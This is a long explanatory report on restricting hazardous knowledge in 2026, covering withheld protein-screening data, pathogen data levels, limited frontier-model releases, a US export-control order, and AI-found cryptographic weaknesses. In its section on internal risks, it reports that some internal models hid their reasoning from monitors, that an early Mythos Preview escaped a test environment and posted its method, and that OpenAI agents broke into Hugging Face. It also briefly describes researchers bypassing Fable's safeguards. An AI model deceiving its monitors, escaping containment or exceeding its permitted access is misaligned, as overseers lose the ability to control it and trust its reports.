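It is also uncertain how dangerous the flaw was, because nobody made the altered proteins to test whether they worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later studied this question with harmless proteins. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, one of the partners, told the National Academies workshop that the difficulty is general, since researchers cannot make a suspected weapon to find out whether it is one.

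### Access to the withheld material

The team still had to decide how much of its data and code to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could check and build on the work, while others wanted to hold back what might help an attacker.

Diggans said that reviewers' opinions of an early report on the project depended on their tolerance for risk. The authors removed information until everyone was satisfied, which gave the most cautious reviewers something close to a veto. EvolutionaryScale's reviewers had agreed easily. Sofroniew thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks.

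*Science* published the paper, and the sensitive material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out how the arrangement works:

- A researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it.
- A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate and relevant.
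- The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
- Approved users sign an agreement, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.
- IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed graded access for an information hazard. Unlike the US officials who wanted something similar for the bird flu papers in 2012, the authors found an organisation before publication to do the vetting, and Microsoft paid for it. Their task was also easier because suppliers already had the fix and did not need to apply for it.

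The committee could be more independent. One of the study's contributors, Tessa Alexanian, works at IBBIS, so a critic who wants to test the study has to apply to an organisation that helped produce it. This may never cause a problem, but allowing appeals to an outside body would be a simple precaution.

### Levels for new pathogen data

Leaving data out of one model does not remove it from the public databases that other developers use. In 2025, more than 100 researchers connected with the fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to make biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "biosecurity data levels", which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

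| Level | What it covers, roughly | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Basic genetic and structural data on viruses of eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, on a secure platform |
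| 4 | Altered viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, includes an estimate that the restrictions would affect about 1 per cent of biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a shorter version of the proposal published in *Science*, also asks governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

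At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their program to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most such studies, and nobody has shown that these platforms can handle it. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the environment, so its weights could not be released openly. But Bloomfield and colleagues think that controlling the data would make it safer to publish other models openly.

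The rules would cover only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would apply to companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write them. They think oversight by the NIH, which funds much of the research, leaves too much to people who are not objective about its risks. Scientists would get a decision within a guaranteed time and could appeal it.

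The proposal also criticises earlier American rules for asking scientists whether a danger is "reasonably anticipated", which people interpret differently, but its own draft levels use the same phrase. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that the Board would have to replace such wording with specific kinds and quantities of data, and that will probably be the hardest part of the job.

The scheme assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn about that trait. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from data that remains open. Jaime Yassif of NTI likewise says it is unresolved whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. Broader controls would weaken the claim that only a small share of science is affected. *The time window before biological AI spreads* also warns that companies and governments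 may hold private data whose effect on a model outsiders cannot easily judge.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, examines how such controls would affect the response to an emergency. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but scientists might also need restricted data on related viruses in the first days. An exemption that took effect automatically and covered close relatives would be safer than one that needed a committee's approval.

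### Checking the work, fair access and cost

Restricting data or code makes it harder to find mistakes. Scientists can apply for the material behind the screening study, but a confidentiality agreement may limit how fully they can explain any errors they find. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that openness should be the default unless there is a very specific need for control. He also noted that many developers now skip journals and post models on their own websites, where a journal's access rules do not apply.

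Access rules can also favour scientists at famous institutions. A committee in Washington or Geneva will find it easier to verify a professor at a large American university than one at a small laboratory in a country it knows little about. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested involving less wealthy scientists in designing the rules. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants clear criteria set in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access. It discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's African office in March 2026.

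Access reviews can also delay research. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who need restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, states that a review may take up to 30 days. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to approve access to human genetic data, and that scientists find some of the committees' decisions arbitrary. A month's wait may not matter to a laboratory with other projects, but it could take up much of a visiting researcher's stay.

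Somebody also has to pay for vetting for as long as the material is dangerous, which could be decades. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the programme permanently. A hypothetical programme that costs $200,000 a year would need an endowment of $5 million if it spent 4 per cent of it annually. Few university laboratories could raise that for one paper. Yassif told the workshop that independent academic researchers and small start-ups lack the money to set up managed access, and that government funders would have to help.

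A shared service would spread the cost. EBRC (2026), a consortium for engineering biology, proposes a federal system that links existing databases and replaces their incompatible access forms with a single agreement. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a secure platform and suggest that user fees could support its running costs. Those fees would be hardest on the laboratories that already have the most trouble getting access. It seems fairer to pay the running costs with public money too, since the restrictions are meant to protect everyone, not just the scientists who use the data.

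## Frontier models released only to chosen users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access only to organisations it had chosen, which were to use the model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI had shared the full GPT-2 with four research institutions in 2019 mainly to study the risks, whereas Anthropic wanted its partners to reduce the risk by repairing important software before other developers had an equally capable model.

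### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave details only of flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which conceals them but lets Anthropic prove later what they were. In 1939 Szilard's allies had wanted journals to provide similar proof by recording who had found what first.

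Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into attacks. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an article in The Decoder, reports a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model wrote two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. The article argues that Anthropic had real evidence of danger, which OpenAI had lacked in 2019.

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That test measures the ability to carry out attacks more than the ability to find flaws, so the model could be unusually dangerous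 even if Schneier is right.

The eleven launch partners included three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The other four were Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. Over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

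In its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Eighteen days later it released two versions of a newer model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. The public could then use the same underlying model as the partners, and Anthropic relied largely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block dangerous uses.

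### The export-control order

On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that the company needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific reasons.

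Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit-writing task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them completed it. This is a good marginal-risk argument against treating that particular bypass as an emergency, but it doesn't show that nobody would find a worse one.

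Commerce Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, S&P Global reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did such assessments. But according to Anthropic, researchers from the center later agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view fairly, it is hard to see why the government could not have asked for a fix before cutting off access.

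The legal basis was also weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

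Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreign nationals from every country.

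Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests it did not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on many of Fable's replies. But the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the program.

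On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed publicly, according to Fortune (2026). Fable returned the next day.

The controls lasted 18 days. By the time they ended, Anthropic had trained a classifier that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. With the order gone, a court has much less reason to decide whether it was lawful. The government's withdrawal from the *Progressive* case in 1979 had the same effect.

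### A voluntary order and a White House request

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing planned for May because of worries about American competitiveness, and that it cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

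The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rests on the president's general authority, instructs only federal agencies, and has no end date. It gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary arrangement for models that the director of the National Security Agency judged powerful enough. Under this arrangement, a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The public might wait much longer than 30 days.

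Trump's order also states that its section on releasing models does not authorise compulsory licensing. This did not help Anthropic, because Commerce relied on a different law.

The next model affected was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) cites no law requiring this, and the arrangement Trump had ordered did not exist yet. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree. American officials have long been able to pressure journal editors without commanding them, and an AI company that needs the government's goodwill is probably easier to influence than a journal editor.

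Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 of them. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but gave no end date more specific than "the coming weeks".

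### Astra and what followed

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in its safety framework. Three days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security requests. Many defenders had complained that the leading models kept refusing legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

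Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra was the first model OpenAI had classed as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI said that access would follow through the Blue tier of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, which also has a Red tier.

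Access has widened mainly for older models. In OpenAI's current list of permissions, both tiers get fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get fewer refusals only within an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its first list of partners with a programme that security teams can apply to. The programme has three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access. All three levels include the company's strongest models, with filters that block less.

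By November some employees doubted that even limited release was safe enough. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026), based on Axios reporting, describes a debate at both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public. Researchers said that some internal models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. The employees are unnamed, so it is hard to tell how widespread the doubts are.

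An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Incidents in 2026 support this. During internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of its method on public websites. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Choosing users carefully protects against misuse by users, but not against harm a model causes before anyone outside the company can use it.

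### What a head start is worth

Restricted access is meant to keep a capability from attackers and give defenders time to repair the flaws the model finds. Keeping the capability from attackers helps even if nobody repairs anything, but only until they can get something similar elsewhere. After that, the only remaining benefit comes from repairs that users have installed.

OpenAI reported on 26 June, 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks. That interval was shorter than the 90 days then usually allowed for fixing a reported flaw. OpenAI also restricted Sol and built safeguards into it, so attackers did not immediately get the same ability. They may have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, which could take several more months.

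Repairs have been slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures from its public dashboard recorded by Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. By early November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch had risen from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

In May Anthropic said the figure was low partly because most deadlines had not passed and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The first reason was much weaker by November.

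Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records nearly five months after the launch. Only about a tenth of the 26,153 possible flaws had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

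Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger. He also questions Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of its findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is less convincing, since withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9 per cent of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure is right. That share may still rise, since most maintainers have not finished checking.

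Partial repair may also protect less than the totals suggest, because an attacker often needs only one flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 20 flaws, that any one of them is enough for a break-in, and that a rival model has a 30 per cent chance of finding each. If k flaws remain, the chance that it finds at least one is:

P(break-in) = 1 − 0.7^k

With all 20 flaws left, this is 99.9 per cent. Fixing 10 lowers it only to 97 per cent and fixing 18 lowers it to 51 per cent, so most of the protection comes from the last few repairs. Real flaws vary in how much they let an attacker do, but the calculation suggests that a head start mainly helps those who can repair nearly everything the model finds.

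The chosen users are mostly organisations that fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. In about the same period, Anthropic knew of fewer than 100 patches for the open-source flaws it had reported. Volunteer projects would probably benefit more from extra people to check and repair flaws than from exclusive access to a better model for finding them.

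### Who gets access, and who decides

Brad Carson, head of a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the government's approach in June "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic complained more mildly, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. But Anthropic had itself chosen the Glasswing partners without an open competition.

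In April, both could reasonably say that they had to act quickly. The autumn's application programmes are an improvement, but the company still judges each applicant, and a rejected security firm needs a reason and somewhere to appeal. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Microsoft's screening study already uses one, IBBIS, to vet requests for the sensitive data.

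Restricted access also favours companies that are already large. Three of the launch partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not get access to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had early access and also sell access to the model to other participants through their cloud services. Anthropic replies that the partners' software runs a very large part of the world's systems, so fixing it protects billions of people who never use the model. This is a good argument for including Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for giving some security vendors an advantage over others.

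Anthropic offered free use worth up to 25 times as much as its donations to open-source groups. Maintainers can use the model to write patches as well as find flaws, but since the shortage is of people, a larger share in cash would have made sense.

Defenders outside the United States have fared worst. All eleven launch partners were American, and the June order cut off foreign nationals completely. When Commerce relaxed the order, Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. Patches protect users everywhere, and Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But a foreign hospital or ministry that runs its own software gains little from the patches or the expansion unless it is given access itself. Foreign governments had good reason to distrust an American list of approved readers for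 the bird flu papers in 2012, and since June they have had more reason to worry that Washington could suddenly withdraw access.

### What each company's restraint depends on

Anthropic wrote in May that if another company released a similar model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could soon attack flawed software cheaply. Anthropic's restraint could then protect only the software that defenders had already fixed. The same limit applies to OpenAI's restraint with Astra.

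So far, neither company has had to give up much. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. A company that sells its strongest cyber functions only to approved customers still earns money from them, and it can sell the rest of the model to everyone else. Either company might therefore keep restricting sales this way even if the other stopped. These restrictions are weak evidence of whether either would refuse to sell a model at all, which some of their employees were discussing in November.

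Refusing to sell would be much more like the credit race between laboratories. In June, Anthropic's best models were offline for 18 days, and its customers were free to switch to competitors' models, which remained on sale. A longer voluntary halt would cost more, and each company would want to know that the others were doing the same. Anthropic's spokesperson said in November that it might hold back "even when it costs us", but outsiders cannot tell in advance how large a cost it would accept.

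A government could remove some of this uncertainty by applying one rule to everyone. Anthropic asked for rules that bind all frontier developers equally, and OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. In June the government instead issued a compulsory order to one company and made an informal request to the other, with different terms and different agencies in charge. Neither company could tell from the other's treatment what would happen to its own next model, so neither had much reason to expect its rival to face the same limits.

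## Cryptography: voluntary review in 1981 and withheld AI discoveries in 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding the methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries, was one of the agencies that passed on their warning. The NSA had first tried to limit what outsiders published about cryptography almost fifty years earlier.

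### A letter and two secrecy orders

Until the 1970s few people outside governments did serious research on cryptography. People who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford showed how strangers could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, an idea called public-key cryptography. A year later three researchers at MIT devised a practical system, RSA, which is still widely used. It could give banks and citizens better privacy, but it could also make messages harder for the NSA to read.

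In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that its conferences and journals might be breaking export law. The law classed encryption as a munition and covered technical information as well as equipment. Meyer wrote as a private member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but journalists soon found out. The agency denied having prompted the letter, and a Senate committee later accepted the denial.

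The letter changed what researchers did, although no official had ordered anything. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October. The MIT group stopped mailing copies of its paper for some months.

The government then turned to patent law. In April 1978 the patent office, on the NSA's advice, imposed secrecy orders on two applications. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was for a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had developed in Seattle. Breaking an order could mean two years in prison, so Davida could not safely discuss his invention with his students. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.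 The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error.

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers had also concluded that using the export rules against cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The NSA had little legal power left over academic papers, so Inman tried to negotiate.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

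Inman feared that published research would help foreign governments choose better codes, or show them that the NSA could read their existing ones. In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its members included Hellman, Davida, Baum and the NSA's general counsel.

They considered a compulsory system and preferred a voluntary one. In February 1981 they proposed a trial that would work roughly like this:

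1. The NSA tells researchers which kinds of cryptographic work concern it.
2. Authors send it manuscripts of that kind before they publish.
3. If the NSA wants something changed or left out, it explains why, as far as secrecy allows.
4. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members, and the president's science adviser picks three from names that the head of the National Academy of Sciences puts forward.
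5. The committee gives advice, and the author decides.

Davida dissented. He thought that the NSA had not shown that open research did harm, and that review would discourage people from entering a field the public needed for its own privacy. He wrote that if the agency wanted to keep its lead, it should do so by outpacing others. He also pointed out that cryptography overlaps with number theory and much of computer science, so it is hard to say which papers an author should submit for review.

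The NSA's reviewers also had a problem that better rules could not have fixed. When they asked an author to delete a theorem, they revealed that it mattered, so a reviewer who wanted to protect a real secret might do better to ask for nothing.

Counting the papers submitted and altered would be a poor measure of the scheme, because it would leave out researchers who never submitted one. Ralph Merkle's case is more informative. In 1989 his employer, Xerox, sent the NSA his paper on some new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a single reviewer who disagreed was able to get the paper released by giving a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet discussion group.

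### How long secret results stayed secret

In two cases from the 1970s, secrecy kept a cryptographic discovery from the public for only a few years. At GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, James Ellis had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970, and Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA system in 1973. GCHQ disclosed neither until 1997, but American researchers published the first idea in 1976 and the second in 1977.

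The second discovery was a general way of attacking ciphers. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request, after strengthening the cipher they were designing for the US government. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in Israel and published it in 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier work in 1994. The secret held for about sixteen years. It protected users of IBM's cipher, but other people designed ciphers without knowing to guard against the attack, and a Japanese one turned out to be very weak.

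### Why control had failed by 2000

Export rules on encryption outlasted the attempt to review papers. Through most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption only if the keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough to try one by one. In 1995 a French researcher used this method to break the encryption on a message from the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

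Foreign companies did not have to sell such weak products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American rules could not stop the sale of these products, and they led customers to buy from foreign companies instead.

Commercial demand made encryption much harder to restrict. In 1977 the buyers of strong encryption were mainly governments and banks, but online shopping later gave retailers and software companies a reason to want it. The Clinton administration tried a compromise in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly while letting the police obtain the keys with legal authorisation. Civil liberties groups and industry rejected it, and officials abandoned it within a few years.

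Software was also easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters then exported the source code legally by printing it as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled for the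 law professor Peter Junger, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. A third challenger, Phil Karn, had lost in a trial court.

By then officials had already relaxed the export rules. In January 2000 they let companies export most retail encryption after a single technical review, and let people post public source code after notifying the government. The court cases added pressure, but no final ruling forced the change. Lost sales probably mattered more, since the rules were costing American companies money without keeping encryption from anyone.

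### From HAWK to the lattice papers

Quantum computers gave cryptographers a new reason to replace their systems, because a large enough one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key system in use. Nobody is publicly known to have built one that large. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first replacements in 2024, from a family of methods called post-quantum cryptography.

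AI companies began to test cryptographic systems with their models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to chosen partners, had found better attacks on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). These results were easy to publish because a flaw in a candidate scheme is easy to avoid, and researchers attack weakened ciphers to learn how much security margin the full version has.

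In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that the release alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers. They had reason to worry even about mathematics that was not obviously about codes, because OpenAI's disproof of a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are has already led to slightly faster attacks on one family of post-quantum systems.

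That family relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption faster, and two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use them. Unstructured lattices are slower but give an attacker fewer patterns to exploit. On 16 November Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers its draft results on both kinds.

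On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, which had launched the day before, has 21 members from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. Its assessment was reassuring for the present. One paper contains an attack on structured lattices that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only on a quantum computer and only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

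An attack that is faster in theory can still be useless in practice because of how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. As an invented example, suppose that for a problem of size n the best old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(10 log₂ n).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^640 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
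| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^1,440 steps |

The new attack is much worse at the smallest size but much better at the largest. The CIRG cryptographers estimate that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the weakest versions of the two standards. They add that the theoretical speed-up applies only when components are enlarged, whereas users of these standards increase security by adding more components of a fixed size.

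They also expect somebody to improve the attack soon, but do not know whether improvements will ever affect real systems. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake told The Block that, judging by history, such large computing requirements end up "melting". Anthropic is slightly less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices than before. CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break today's systems.

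### What officials and companies have confirmed

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

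Some readers initially thought this meant the lattice papers. A US official said it concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*.

On 5 December the companies confirmed this in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had independently discovered that some encryption in use online is weaker than people thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there, and they have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

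*OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, an unconfirmed report in The Information, says that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* says he warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and that the work continues for people with a need to know.

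| Claim | Who made it | Standing on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The companies, and the NSA without naming them | Confirmed by them, without published proof |
| NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses | The companies | No public check, though the NSA still recommends the standards |
| The weaknesses affect RSA or elliptic curves | The head of Cloudflare, and some cryptographers by inference | Unconfirmed |
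| Somebody can break bank or Bitcoin encryption in practice | Rumours | No public evidence |
| OpenAI restricted its researchers' use of its models | The Information | Unconfirmed by OpenAI |

The NSA's guidance encouraged the inference about elliptic curves. The agency told operators to find and remove several methods the government had not approved, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken. It even allows RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap.

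Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, concluded in a hurried blog post that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Critics answered that the NSA had dropped one such curve from its approved list years earlier, so the guidance he relied on might just repeat old policy. That is a fair objection to his evidence, but it doesn't show he was wrong. Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from the curve the NSA had dropped. They may know more than the public, or they may have decided that waiting was too risky.

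### Two weeks of hints

Outsiders had Anthropic's drafts for two weeks before publication, and hints began to come out in the second week. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* gives the timeline. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI laboratories were withholding cryptographic discoveries. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder who said he had received a briefing that included Anthropic's paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. A hash doesn't hide a short, guessable title well, and someone had recovered it by the next morning.

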